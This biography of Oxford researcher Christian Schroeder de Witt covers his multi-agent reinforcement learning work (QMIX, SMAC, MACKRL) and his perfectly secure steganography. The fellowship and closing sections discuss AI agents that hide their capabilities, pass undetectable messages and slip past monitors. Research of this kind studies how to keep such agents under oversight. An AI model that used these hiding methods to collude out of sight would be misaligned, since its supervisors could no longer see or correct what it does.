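# Christian Schroeder de Witt: career and research in multi-agent learning and security

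## Education, posts and funding

Christian Schroeder de Witt is a machine-learning researcher who leads the Oxford Witt Lab in the University of Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. As a doctoral student, he helped develop methods for teaching several AI agents (programs that observe their surroundings and choose actions) to work as a team, including the algorithm QMIX and a set of test problems based on the video game StarCraft II. He has since turned to the harm that interacting agents can cause, for instance by passing each other hidden messages, and he calls the study of such threats multi-agent security. The two subjects are closely related because agents that can coordinate without an open channel can do so even if the people who run them don't approve.

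### Teams of learning agents

His early work is mostly in reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. A robot learning to walk might gain reward for every metre it covers and lose some each time it falls. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks represent the policy or the estimates it is based on.

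In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one reward. Suppose five robots have to clear a warehouse. Each robot's camera shows only the aisle in front of it, the robots have no radio link, and the team earns a point for every crate that reaches the loading bay. Schroeder de Witt explained in his thesis, *Coordination and Communication in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), that both of the obvious ways to train such a team have problems.

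An engineer could treat the five robots as one machine with a single controller. That controller could in principle learn any kind of teamwork, but the number of joint actions it must choose from grows exponentially with the number of robots. If each robot has ten possible actions, five robots have 100,000 joint actions at every step, and ten robots have ten billion. The controller would also need all five camera views at once, which no robot has while the team is working.

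Or the engineer could let each robot learn alone and treat the other four as part of the warehouse. This works easily with large teams, and each robot needs only its own camera. But the other robots are learning too, so each robot's surroundings keep changing. A move that worked yesterday because a teammate stood aside may cause a collision today. Independent learners also provably cannot represent some joint behaviour that a single controller could learn.

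Centralised training with decentralised execution is a compromise between the two. During training, in a simulator or laboratory, the software has access to every camera view and the position of every crate, which helps determine which robot's move earned the point. Each robot's final policy takes only that robot's own observations as input, so the team no longer needs the central information when it starts work. It is difficult to use this information during training without coming to depend on it, and much of Schroeder de Witt's doctoral work consists of ways to do so.

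### Degrees and doctorate

He took two master's degrees at Oxford, an MPhys in physics and an MSc in computer science, according to his University of Oxford departmental profile, *Christian Schroeder de Witt*. During the computer science degree he proved an incompleteness theorem about the ZX-calculus, according to a biography, also titled *Christian Schroeder de Witt*, from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that has funded him. The ZX-calculus is a graphical language in which researchers draw quantum processes as networks and reason about them by redrawing the networks under fixed rules. The theorem showed that the rules then in use could not derive every true equation between networks. A completed version of the calculus has since become a common tool in quantum computing.

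Before his doctorate, Schroeder de Witt spent the summer of 2016 as an intern at Man AHL, an investment firm that trades using computer models. His supervisor there, Anthony Ledford, encouraged him to return to Oxford for a DPhil, the university's name for a PhD. He writes in his thesis acknowledgements that his career might have taken a different direction without Ledford and the Oxford professor Stephen Roberts.

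Schroeder de Witt wrote his thesis as a member of St Catherine's College, Oxford, and dated it Trinity (summer) term 2021. Philip Torr supervised him and hosted him in the Torr Vision Group in the Department of Engineering Science. Shimon Whiteson, who ran a reinforcement learning group (WhiRL), co-supervised. Jakob Foerster was a collaborator rather than a supervisor. Schroeder de Witt credits him with "inciting my interest in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning" and with providing encouragement and opportunities throughout the degree. Foerster later headed the group where Schroeder de Witt was a postdoc.

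Companies and public bodies with practical interests in the subject funded his doctorate. Microsoft UK and Free the Drones, a project under the Innovation Fund Denmark, paid for the first three years. Armasuisse Science and Technology, the research arm of the Swiss defence procurement agency, paid for the fourth. The warehouse problem also applies to drones, since each sees only its own surroundings and cannot always count on a radio link. In the thesis, he thanks Brad Beach of a Danish test centre for unmanned aircraft for his advice. Armasuisse was also a partner in one of his fellowships several years later.

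During his doctorate, he did two placements outside multi-agent learning. In the summer of 2019 he worked at Google AI in Zurich on AutoML, which automates design choices that engineers normally make when building a learning system, and on self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. In the summer of 2020 he joined the Frontier Development Lab, a research programme that brings machine-learning researchers together with space and earth scientists, where he learned some climate science.

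His thesis moves from teams that learn to act together to agents that communicate only through their actions. This last topic led him towards hidden messages. According to his Foresight Institute biography, his examiner Frans Oliehoek called the thesis a "standard reference in the field", and it won a doctoral impact award funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder. The biography is promotional, and an examiner's praise is weak evidence of influence compared with how other researchers used the algorithms.

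### Climate work and postdoctoral posts

Climate was a serious side interest for Schroeder de Witt in these years. Thomas Hornigold, a fellow member of Oxford's climate circles, introduced him to solar geoengineering, the idea of cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space. In 2019 they proposed treating it as a learning problem. Whoever ran such a scheme would have to decide repeatedly how much reflective material to release and where, while the results appeared slowly in a system too complicated to work out by hand. Reinforcement learning suits this kind of problem because it deals with sequences of choices whose reward comes late, and having several governments act at once makes the problem multi-agent. The proposal won a "Best Idea" award from Climate Change AI, a community of researchers who apply machine learning to climate problems, but it did not demonstrate that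 a learned policy could manage the climate safely.

He also joined a working group on retroactive carbon pricing led by the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, and worked with the Oxford Net Zero research programme on cutting the emissions of small and medium-sized firms. Climate never became his main field, but it is still one of the areas in which the Witt Lab wants to demonstrate its methods.

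After his doctorate he was a postdoctoral researcher in Foerster's Oxford group, FLAIR, and then in Torr's group, where he had been a student. He visited Mila, the AI institute in Quebec, to work with Bengio, whom he already knew from the carbon-pricing group. In February 2024 he went to Berkeley as a visiting researcher at Constellation, a centre that hosts people working on AI safety. In 2022 he was chosen as one of thirty European "rising strategists" under 35 by the International Strategy Forum of Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, and the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

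By December 2025 he had become a Research Fellow and Stipendiary Lecturer at Oxford, according to *Christian Schroeder de Witt*, a biography from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. As a lecturer, he taught computer science at St Catherine's, his old college, giving small-group tutorials in machine learning and the core parts of the degree. He separately taught advanced material to doctoral students in Oxford's training centre for autonomous machines.

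### The Oxford Witt Lab and its fellowships

He now heads the Oxford Witt Lab for Trust in AI, usually called OWL. No founding date is on record, but the lab existed by November 2025, when the university described him as its head in a fellowship announcement. Its stated purpose is "technical assurance", meaning auditable evidence that an AI system will stay within set limits even when someone tries to make it misbehave. The lab also runs an advice service for organisations that deploy AI. His departmental profile lists the BBC's verification team, Adobe, Google DeepMind and the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore among his collaborators.

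Three fellowships support him, and all of them arrived within a short time.

The Royal Academy of Engineering awarded him an early-career Research Fellowship in its 2025 round. According to the University of Oxford's announcement, *Oxford Engineering researcher honoured with Royal Academy of Engineering Fellowship*, the purpose is to counter threats from generative AI. He says he aims to "forecast, characterise, and pre-empt AI-driven threats before they escalate". The work includes tools to detect deepfakes, genuine pictures presented in a false context, and concealed content. The university lists Adobe, Armasuisse and the BBC as partners, and the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Research Fellowships 2025* also lists the UK Intelligence Community. Neither announcement gives the amount of funding or a formal project title.

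The AI2050 Early Career Fellowship comes from Schmidt Sciences, a non-profit that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy founded in 2024. Princeton University's *Tri Dao and Ellen Zhong named AI2050 Fellows by Schmidt Sciences* (2025) dates the awards to 5 November 2025 and reports three years of funding for 21 early-career fellows. The Oxford Witt Lab's website gives the value of Schroeder de Witt's fellowship as $500,000, the same amount that Northeastern University's *Shi Named AI2050 Early Career Fellow* reports for another early-career fellow. Torr, his former supervisor, received a senior fellowship in the same round for an AI system to assist historians. The University of Oxford's *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* describes Schroeder de Witt's project but does not give its title. He is to study AI agents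 that conceal what they can do, exchange secret messages or carry out attacks that no monitor detects. He aims to establish mathematically where detection becomes impossible and to design systems that stay safe without relying on it.

His largest award is an EPSRC Open Fellowship for *Foundations of Systemic Alignment and Introspection for Trustworthy Multi-Agent AI*. The University of Oxford's *Two EPSRC Open Fellowships awarded to Oxford engineers* gives its value as approximately £2.3 million and its date as 2026; the lab gives a more exact figure of £2.26 million over five years. The planned work ranges from the mathematics of security to methods for testing groups of agents. He intends to hire four postdoctoral researchers across his awards, a considerable expansion for a new group. In June 2026, his departmental profile still listed him as an "incoming" EPSRC fellow.

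Published totals for his funding differ, mainly because they count different things. The lab's figure of over £3.5 million covers the fellowships and several research grants it secured in a single year. His departmental profile gives the same figure for money he has secured as sole principal investigator, without stating a period. Schmidt Sciences' *Christian Schroeder de Witt* reports over $4 million from funders including UKRI (the national agency to which EPSRC belongs), the Royal Academy of Engineering, Schmidt Futures, the Foresight Institute and Open Philanthropy. At roughly $1.3 to the pound, £3.5 million is about $4.6 million, so the two totals are compatible.

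An earlier version of the Schmidt Sciences profile listed only $2.2 million and did not mention UKRI, so the EPSRC award probably explains the rise. However, adding that £2.26 million award to the earlier total would bring it past $5 million, so "over $4 million" is either cautious or omits something. Subtracting the EPSRC and AI2050 awards from the lab's figure of £3.5 million leaves roughly £0.9 million for the Royal Academy fellowship and the research grants together, which nobody has itemised.

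### Position in late 2026

His formal position at Oxford changed during 2026, but the department's notices are hard to reconcile. In June his profile listed him as an Associate Member of Faculty and a principal investigator. *New academic appointments and awards at the Department of Engineering Science*, a 2026 University of Oxford notice, lists "Christian Schroeder di Witt", almost certainly a misspelling of his name, among five people who received the title of Associate Professor. The notice lists new appointments separately, so it does not show that he took up a new job.

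On 30 September 2026, *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, a University of Oxford article about the Witt Lab's research, listed Schroeder de Witt, the lab's head, with an Oxford visiting title. Universities normally give such titles to people whose main employment is elsewhere, so he may have moved during the summer while continuing to lead the group. The article still presents the lab as part of Oxford Engineering, with an Oxford undergraduate and a doctoral student leading one of its projects. His main employer at the end of 2026 is uncertain.

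## Doctoral work on teams of learning agents

The thesis starts from the dilemma of the five warehouse robots. If each robot learns alone, it keeps disrupting what the others have learned, but a single joint policy soon becomes unmanageable and is hard to split among them.

Schroeder de Witt notes that finding even a nearly optimal policy for such a team is NEXP-complete, which means that no algorithm can solve every problem of this kind efficiently. But the proofs rely on artificial puzzles, such as covering a rectangle with tiles that must match their neighbours, and real tasks may be much easier. He concludes that researchers should find out by experiment which methods suit which tasks, so the thesis introduces new sets of test problems along with its new algorithms.

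### How QMIX works

Tabish Rashid and colleagues introduced the first of these algorithms in *QMIX* (2018). They expanded the work in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which makes up most of the thesis chapter on the algorithm.

QMIX is a form of Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the total reward that will follow each available action if it acts well afterwards, then takes the action with the highest estimate, or Q-value. For a team, value factorisation builds the value of a joint action, Q_tot, from one estimate per agent, Q_a. An earlier method, value decomposition networks (VDN), adds the agents' estimates, whereas QMIX learns a more flexible way to combine them.

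Each agent has its own neural network, which takes in what the agent has seen and done and produces a Q-value for each action the agent can take. During training, a mixing network combines the Q-values of the agents' chosen actions into Q_tot. Other networks, called hypernetworks, take the full state of the warehouse as input and set the mixing network's weights, so one robot's estimate can count for more when it is near the loading bay.

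The mixing network must satisfy one condition for every agent a:

∂Q_tot/∂Q_a ≥ 0

If one agent's estimate rises while the others stay the same, the team's estimate never falls. QMIX guarantees this by keeping the mixing weights zero or positive. It feeds the full state only to the hypernetworks, because the team's estimate should be able to rise or fall as the state changes. More crates in an aisle, for example, might be good or bad for the team.

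The condition is useful because the robots can maximise Q_tot by each choosing the action it rates highest. If the first robot in any joint action switches to its highest-rated action, its own estimate rises or stays the same, so Q_tot cannot fall. The same is true as each of the other four robots switches in turn. Once all five have switched, Q_tot is at least as high as before. Since this holds from any starting point, no joint action has a higher Q_tot than this one. With ten actions each, the robots can find the best of 100,000 joint actions by checking only 50 values. They do so without exchanging messages, although if the estimates are wrong they will choose the wrong joint action.

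Training uses the same shortcut. After each step, the algorithm compares its estimate of Q_tot with a target, which is the reward the team just received plus the discounted Q_tot of the best next joint action. It then adjusts all the networks to reduce the squared difference. The correction passes back through the mixing network to each agent's network, so the agents can learn from a shared reward without anyone dividing it among them in advance. After training, the team can discard the mixing network and hypernetworks.

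### A game that addition gets wrong

A small two-agent game shows the benefit of the extra flexibility. Agent 1's first move determines which of two games they play next, and agent 2's first move has no effect. In the safe game, every pair of actions earns the team a reward of 7. In the risky game, the reward depends on both agents' actions. The table lists these rewards alongside the values each algorithm learned.

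| Actions in the risky game | True reward | VDN's estimate | QMIX's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 0 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| A and B | 1 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| B and A | 1 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
| B and B | 8 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

The best plan is to enter the risky game and have both agents play B. The agents acted at random throughout training, so both algorithms trained on every outcome and differed only in the values they could represent.

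This table cannot be represented by adding a fixed amount for each agent's action, because the values of "A and A" and "B and B" would then have to add up to the same total as the two mixed outcomes. Here the totals are 8 and 2. VDN can therefore only approximate the table, and it values the best outcome at about 6.5. It still ranks "B and B" highest within the risky game, but 6.5 is less than 7, so agent 1 chooses the safe game and the team earns 7. QMIX learns the correct values and earns 8.

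QMIX cannot exactly represent games in which an agent's best action depends on what its teammates are doing at that moment, because it gives each agent a single ranking of its actions. If the reward for "A and A" in the risky game were 2 instead of 0, for example, each agent should match its teammate's action, which a single ranking cannot express. The same problem arises when two robots have to lift a heavy crate together and would drop it if only one of them lifted.

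In this example, QMIX's closest fit still ranks "B and B" first, so the team acts correctly even though the values are inaccurate. In other games, the closest fit ranks the wrong joint action first. Schroeder de Witt cites work by Anuj Mahajan and colleagues showing that the restriction can keep QMIX from learning the best policy, and that more random exploration makes this worse. *Weighted QMIX* (2020), a follow-up, tries to make the method work in more games by giving better joint actions more weight in training. A separate problem arises when a robot's camera cannot distinguish two situations that call for different actions. The robot's ranking of actions will then be wrong in one of them, and the mixing network cannot correct it.

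### The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge

To test QMIX on something harder, the researchers built the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) from the video game StarCraft II. Earlier projects had mostly trained one central controller to play the whole game, including its economy. SMAC keeps only the battles and gives each soldier its own agent, which sees only within a fixed radius. The enemy army follows the game's built-in scripts. A team has between 2 and 27 agents, each with up to 70 actions to choose from.

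The version in the thesis has 14 scenarios. Some pit identical armies against each other, some give the enemy more soldiers, and some require a particular trick. In one, six soldiers must block a narrow passage to avoid being surrounded by 24 enemies. The table gives the median share of battles won in six scenarios at the end of training. The scripted rule sends the whole team after the nearest enemy.

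| Scenario | Independent Q-learning | VDN | QMIX | Scripted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 against 8, two unit types | 10% | 84% | 97% | 42% |
| 3 ranged units against 5 melee units | 45% | 91% | 87% | 0% |
| 24 against 24 | 99% | 94% | 85% | 43% |
| 10 against 12, three unit types | 0% | 1% | 69% | 0% |
| 27 against 30 | 0% | 0% | 49% | 0% |
| 6 against 24, narrow passage | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

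QMIX matched or beat the other methods in 12 of the 14 scenarios. Its scores averaged about 65%, compared with 53% for VDN and 31% for independent Q-learning, in which each agent learns alone. It made almost no progress on three of the hardest scenarios. The scores date from 2020, and results from different versions of StarCraft II are not always comparable.

QMIX can represent more games than VDN, as the two-step game shows, but this explains only a small part of its lead in StarCraft. The researchers found that most of the trained mixing networks combined the agents' values in what was nearly a weighted sum. They then removed the mixing network's nonlinear step but kept both of its layers. This version could produce only weighted sums, yet it kept most of the advantage. A version with a single layer, which could represent exactly the same sums, did worse, so the second layer seems to have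 made the weights easier to learn. Access to the full state during training also helped considerably, but adding it to VDN did not close the gap.

The team also released PyMARL, a code library containing QMIX and its main competing algorithms, which helped other groups run the same comparisons.

### Robots with several controllers

Q-learning has to compare actions, which is easy when a soldier can move in four directions, but it can't compare every action when a motor can apply any force within a range. FACMAC extends value factorisation to these continuous actions. It is an actor-critic method, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates their value during training. Because the agents don't need the critic after training, the critic can combine their values in any way, including ways that QMIX's condition rules out.

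FACMAC also changes how the actors learn by adjusting all the agents' actions together. In MADDPG, an earlier method, each agent improves its own action while treating its teammates' actions as fixed. The researchers built a game in which reward rises only along a narrow diagonal path, so either agent loses reward by moving alone. MADDPG got stuck at the start, but it reached the best outcome when they changed it to adjust both agents' actions together.

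They created Multi-Agent MuJoCo for more realistic tests. It divides control of each simulated robot from a popular benchmark among several agents. For example, six agents might each control one joint of a running robot and share the reward for moving forward. A setting determines how far along the body each agent can sense. A real robot might need to divide control this way if its internal communications were slow or could fail.

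FACMAC outperformed MADDPG on every continuous task tested, and the gap was widest with many agents. But a version of QMIX adapted to continuous actions did about as well as FACMAC, which suggests that the factorisation mattered more than the rest of the algorithm. In a chase where the team lost points if one agent caught the prey without help nearby, only the critic without QMIX's condition learned to catch it, but that critic did significantly worse on the harder StarCraft scenarios.

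### Coordinating through common knowledge

With QMIX and FACMAC, each agent still makes its own decisions after training. MACKRL lets agents make some decisions jointly without communicating. It relies on common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone in a group knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on without end.

Suppose two warehouse robots face each other with a crate between them. Each knows how far the other's camera reaches, so each can work out that both of them see the crate and that both know this. If they use the same joint policy and the same list of random numbers, and the policy's only input is their common knowledge, they will compute the same plan, in which one lifts the left side and the other lifts the right. A third robot watching from behind sees them both, but it has no common knowledge with them because they cannot see it.

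The knowledge two agents share may leave out something important that only one of them sees. MACKRL therefore uses three levels of control. The top level divides the team into pairs. A controller for each pair then either chooses a joint action or lets each agent choose its own action using everything it sees.

The researchers tested MACKRL on three StarCraft scenarios, with 20 training runs for each method. MACKRL needed less experience to learn than QMIX and reached similar final win rates. In one run they examined, the pair controllers learned to leave decisions to individuals when the pair had few enemies in shared view, as the theory would predict. The method has two main drawbacks. A team of 11 can split into pairs in 10,395 ways, so for large teams the method can consider only a sample of the pairings. Agents with noisy sensors can also disagree about what knowledge they share. In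 a simple game, performance fell gradually as the researchers added noise, but they did not repeat that test in StarCraft.

### His share of the work

These were joint projects, and the thesis reproduces the papers almost word for word. It also includes statements of what Schroeder de Witt contributed, which his supervisor, Philip Torr, countersigned.

- **QMIX and SMAC:** Rashid and Mikayel Samvelyan were the joint lead authors of the 2020 paper. Schroeder de Witt, the third author, helped develop the ideas and software, ran preliminary experiments and helped write the paper.
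- **FACMAC and Multi-Agent MuJoCo:** He was one of three equal first authors, with Bei Peng and Rashid. He contributed ideas and software, designed and ran experiments, co-wrote the preliminary paper and edited the final one.
- **MACKRL:** He and Jakob Foerster were equal first authors. He worked on the ideas and software, designed and ran experiments, and co-wrote the paper.

His most influential doctoral work is therefore the part in which his role was smallest.

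### Later tests

The QMIX experiments tested only one kind of independent learner, which performed poorly. In 2020, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues examined whether the StarCraft tasks needed centralised methods by using independent PPO, in which each agent learns alone with proximal policy optimisation. This standard algorithm limits how far each update can change a policy, which may help in a team because each agent's behaviour shifts less abruptly for the others.

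In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) took independent learning's strong performance on these tasks as one sign that SMAC was outliving its usefulness. Newer algorithms were also winning nearly every battle in most scenarios. Samvelyan, Foerster and Shimon Whiteson, who had all worked on the original benchmark, were among the co-authors.

In their most damaging experiment, they trained blind agents that knew only their own identity and how much time had passed, and so could do little more than repeat a memorised sequence of moves. In several scenarios, including the 8-against-8 battle in which QMIX had scored 97%, these agents won as often as agents that could see. The blind agents failed to learn a good policy in only four of the 14 scenarios.

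Memorising worked because each scenario always began with the same units in the same places. The agents could also see so far that each had little information the others lacked. SMAC was supposed to test whether agents could coordinate when each saw only part of the battle, but many of its scenarios barely tested this. The finding doesn't affect QMIX's mathematics, but it makes a high SMAC score much weaker evidence of teamwork under uncertainty.

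In SMACv2, the units and starting positions change randomly between battles. An optional harder setting guarantees a clear view of an enemy only to the first agent that spots it, so teammates have to infer the enemy's position from that agent's behaviour. Leading algorithms, including QMIX, performed poorly in many of the new scenarios.

QMIX has lasted better than the benchmark. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style survey, presents it as one of the main ways to factorise a team's value, but warns that some problems don't allow this.

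### The thesis's afterword

In the afterword, Schroeder de Witt calls the lack of relevant benchmarks one of the field's most important problems. He wants test problems that look more like real applications, but adds that greater realism makes it more important that the research benefits humanity. He lists disaster response, delivery and manufacturing as good uses of autonomous control, and says the spread of lethal autonomous weapons "raises legitimate concerns". The FACMAC chapter also acknowledges that its methods might be used in autonomous warfare.

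He encourages young researchers to work on climate change, mainly by applying multi-agent learning to new models that combine the economy with the climate and allow for tipping points. He has already worked with others on how large fossil fuel companies might decarbonise.

The technical problems he leaves open include proving when value factorisation converges, making MACKRL work with noise and larger teams, and extending the thesis's final method, in which agents communicate through their actions. The security of AI agents is not among them, although earlier chapters mention it. In the background chapter, he notes that adversaries might intercept or forge messages between agents. In the FACMAC chapter, he and his co-authors advise that robots trained with these methods should pass fairness and security checks before deployment.

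## From communication between agents to hidden messages

In the last research chapter of his thesis, Schroeder de Witt studied an agent that has information for its partner but no channel for sending it, so it can only carry on with its task while the partner watches. He and Samuel Sokota of Carnegie Mellon University were equal first authors of the paper behind the chapter, and tossed a coin to decide whose name went first, according to the thesis's authorship statement. They later used the same mathematics to hide messages from an eavesdropper.

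### Talking through moves

In *Communicating via Markov Decision Processes* (2021), Sokota, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call the problem a Markov coding game. A sender receives a random message and then plays an unrelated game. The receiver watches the whole game and guesses the message. Their shared score is the reward from the game, plus a bonus, ζ, if the guess is right.

Ordinary trial and error can easily go wrong here. In the paper's smallest example, the sender has one of two equally likely messages to send and makes one move, worth 4, 3 or 0 points. If it first learns always to take the 4, its move reveals nothing about the message, so the receiver learns to ignore it and the sender has no reason to try another. The pair then averages 4 + ζ/2. If the sender used the 4-point move for one message and the 3-point move for the other, they could average 3.5 + ζ, which is better whenever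 ζ is more than 1, but neither agent can reach that average by changing only its own behaviour.

The researchers avoided this problem by separating play from communication. They first trained a policy for the game alone, rewarding it for its score and, to an adjustable degree, for varying its moves. They then used the message to settle choices that the policy would otherwise make at random. The variation matters because the agent signals by choosing among several good moves.

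### Minimum-entropy coupling

Suppose a warehouse robot has to signal "yes" or "no", both equally likely, to a partner watching it. Its policy is to turn left 75% of the time, which earns 4 points, and right 25% of the time, which earns 3. A coupling is a table of joint probabilities in which each message's row adds up to the probability of that message and each move's column adds up to the probability of that move.

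Many tables meet this condition. If the robot ignored the message, "yes" would go with a left turn 37.5% of the time and so would "no", and the partner would learn nothing. The minimum-entropy coupling makes the move as informative as possible:

| Message | Left | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| No | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Total | 75% | 25% | 100% |

For "yes" the robot always turns left, and for "no" it tosses a fair coin. A right turn therefore means the answer is "no", while a left turn raises the chance of "yes" from one half to two thirds. If the robot then faces another turn with the same odds, a new coupling starts from the partner's updated belief, and a second left turn raises the chance to eight ninths. Over a long game, many weak hints can add up to a complete message.

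The robot still turns left 75% of the time overall, because the columns guarantee it. Its average score also stays at 3.75, since it earns 4 points when the message is "yes" and an average of 3.5 when it is "no". Sokota and colleagues proved that this holds for whole games, because every sequence of moves keeps its original probability.

The guarantee applies only on average across messages. A robot that sent "yes" every day would always turn left, and an observer could notice. The score is also unchanged only compared with the randomised policy. A robot with nothing to communicate could earn 4 points every time by never turning right.

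The name comes from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The information that a move A gives about a message M is

I(M; A) = H(M) + H(A) − H(M, A)

where H(M) and H(A) are the entropies of the message and the move, and H(M, A) is the entropy of the two together. The odds of the messages and the moves fix the first two terms, so the move reveals most when the joint entropy is lowest. In the example, the coupling has a joint entropy of 1.5 bits and the move carries about 0.31 bits of information. If the robot ignored the message, the joint entropy would be about 1.81 bits and the move would carry none. Finding the exact minimum is impractical for large tables, but the researchers could use a recent fast approximation that comes within one bit of it.

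### Pictures sent through Pong

In the first experiment, the sender had to cross a 4×4 grid from corner to corner within eight moves. The shortest routes take six moves, and there are 20 of them. The two spare moves allow far more routes, so the sender can encode many messages in its choice of route.

The comparison method trained an agent to reach the corner and communicate at the same time. The researchers gave the agent a perfect receiver, which calculated the most likely message from the agent's current policy. Both methods did well with 8 and 32 possible messages. With 128, the trained agent got its message across only slightly more than half the time, while the coupling method stayed at or near the best possible result.

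The next tests used far larger sets of messages. In Cartpole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in Pong it plays a simple version of table tennis. Each message was a black-and-white picture, with 256 pixels in Cartpole and 484 in Pong, so Pong had more than 10^145 possible messages. The agent had only two moves in each game and no separate way to signal, so every signal was also a move in the game.

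When there was no noise, the agent sent whole pictures without error and still earned the maximum score in both games, 500 in Cartpole and 21 in Pong. The Pong results show that this depended on how strongly the researchers had trained it to favour score over variety.

| Emphasis on score (log β) | Pong score | Wrong pixels out of 484 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −15.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 21 | 0 |
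| 5 | 21 | 0 |
| 6 | 21 | 67 |
| 7 | 21 | 231 |

At the lowest setting, the agent varied its moves so much that it lost badly. At the highest, it played perfectly, but its moves were so predictable that the receiver did little better than random guessing, which would get 242 pixels wrong. Only the two middle settings produced both a perfect game and a perfect picture.

The researchers also replaced some of the agent's moves with random ones. With 5% of moves replaced, the best Pong agent still sent its picture perfectly, but its score fell to about 12. Cartpole agents mostly kept their scores but got a few pixels wrong. With half the moves replaced, both the play and the pictures were poor.

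### From games to steganography

The version of the paper published in 2022 proposes, in a paragraph on future work, using the method for secrecy, which the thesis chapter does not. An agent under hostile observation could do its usual job while an ally read the message from its moves, and the agent could then deny having communicated. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon and Martin Strohmeier of Armasuisse, which helped fund Schroeder de Witt's doctorate, had joined as authors since the thesis version.

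Strohmeier remarked in passing that the work on couplings reminded him of steganography, according to Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media*. Steganography hides the existence of a message inside ordinary-looking content. Encryption hides only what a message means, so an observer can still see that someone is sending secrets.

In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin gave steganography a mathematical definition of security. It compares the probability distribution of ordinary content, C, with that of content carrying a hidden message, S, using a measure called relative entropy:

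D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) log [C(x) / S(x)]

The sum is over every possible piece of content x. It equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, and Cachin called a system perfectly secure in that case. An eavesdropper who sees only the content then cannot tell whether it hides a message, however much computing power or data they have.

In *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* (2022), Schroeder de Witt, Sokota, Foerster, Kolter and Strohmeier proved two results about this definition. They presented the paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023.

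The first result is that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling between the encrypted message and ordinary content. This follows closely from the definitions, because perfect security requires the content's probabilities, averaged over all encrypted messages, to stay the same as usual, just as the robot's left turns had to add up to 75%.

The second result is that the perfectly secure methods that convey the most information are exactly those that come from a minimum-entropy coupling. The proof uses the same equation as the game. The entropy of the encrypted message is fixed, and perfect security fixes the entropy of the content, so only the joint entropy can vary.

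The researchers then tested an approximate method on machine-generated text, speech and images. Its measured divergence was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while that of three earlier methods was many orders of magnitude larger. The new method also generally conveyed more information in the same amount of content, although its most efficient version was slow. In *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026), researchers outside the team accept that the method is perfectly secure, but object that it makes some errors in transmission and is too slow to be practical with a language model's full vocabulary.

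The two lines of work have continued to share methods. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) tests a newer coupling method on both the communication games and steganography.

### Reception and intended users

The paper received unusual attention for work in information theory. Quanta and Scientific American both published articles about it, and the security expert Bruce Schneier posted the abstract on his blog. Schroeder de Witt's biographies also cite an honour from Quanta. Schmidt Sciences lists it as "Biggest Discovery of the Year", and MATS as one of 2023's biggest discoveries in computer science.

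Schroeder de Witt presented the work mainly as a tool for people under censorship. He told the University of Oxford that it could be valuable to journalists and aid workers in countries where encryption is illegal. He also warned that the authorities might find the steganography app on a user's phone, a risk that proofs about the messages cannot remove. The University of Oxford's *New breakthrough enables perfectly secure digital communications* reports that the team filed for a patent and planned to license the method free for non-commercial use. Jessica Fridrich, who studies steganography at Binghamton University, told Quanta that criminals would use it too.

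The widely repeated figure of about 225 kilobytes hidden in 30 seconds of machine-generated voicemail looks wrong, and the authors probably meant 225 kilobits. Schroeder de Witt gave the figure in kilobytes to Quanta, and the paper does the same. But the paper also puts the randomness of this audio at 0.35 bits per sample, with 24,000 samples a second, which allows at most 252 kilobits in 30 seconds, or about 32 kilobytes.

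### The "25-year open problem"

Schmidt Sciences credits Schroeder de Witt with "solving the 25-year open problem of perfectly secure steganography". He and his colleagues made a narrower claim in the paper, writing that, to the best of their knowledge, their algorithms were the first to guarantee perfect security for any distribution of ordinary content.

Perfectly secure methods already existed for special cases. Cachin's 1998 paper covered content that is uniformly random. In 2008, Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, constructed methods for content whose parts are independent and follow the same distribution. Boris and Daniil Ryabko later handled content in which each part depends on a limited number of earlier ones, and their method worked even when the distribution wasn't known in advance. Real language and images fit none of these cases well, so a general method was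 a substantial advance. But the 25 years are counted from Cachin's definition, and other researchers solved parts of the problem during that time.

The general result also depends on Cachin's assumptions that the sender and receiver already share a secret key and that the eavesdropper can read the content but not alter it. His most restrictive assumption is that the sender knows the exact probability distribution of ordinary content. This is possible when a generative model produces the content, because the model's probabilities are available. Cachin told Quanta Magazine that knowing the exact distribution is not feasible for text written by people.

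The method makes a hidden message indistinguishable from other output of the same model, which protects a user only if sending such output is normal. A dissident whose friends all write their own messages might attract suspicion by sending machine-written ones. "Everything depends on what will be typical," Fridrich said. As AI-generated content becomes more common, such messages are less likely to stand out.

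Schroeder de Witt shares the credit for this work. The Foresight Institute calls it a "breakthrough result" that he achieved jointly with Sokota, which is closer to the record than the Schmidt Sciences account.

### The turn to AI safety

A method that hides a dissident's messages from a censor could also hide AI agents' messages from the people who supervise them. If two agents could exchange perfectly hidden messages, a monitor that read everything they wrote would find nothing unusual. In his Foresight Institute talk *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents*, Schroeder de Witt argued that advanced agents' capacity for "perfect stealth" would soon be the biggest concern in AI safety.

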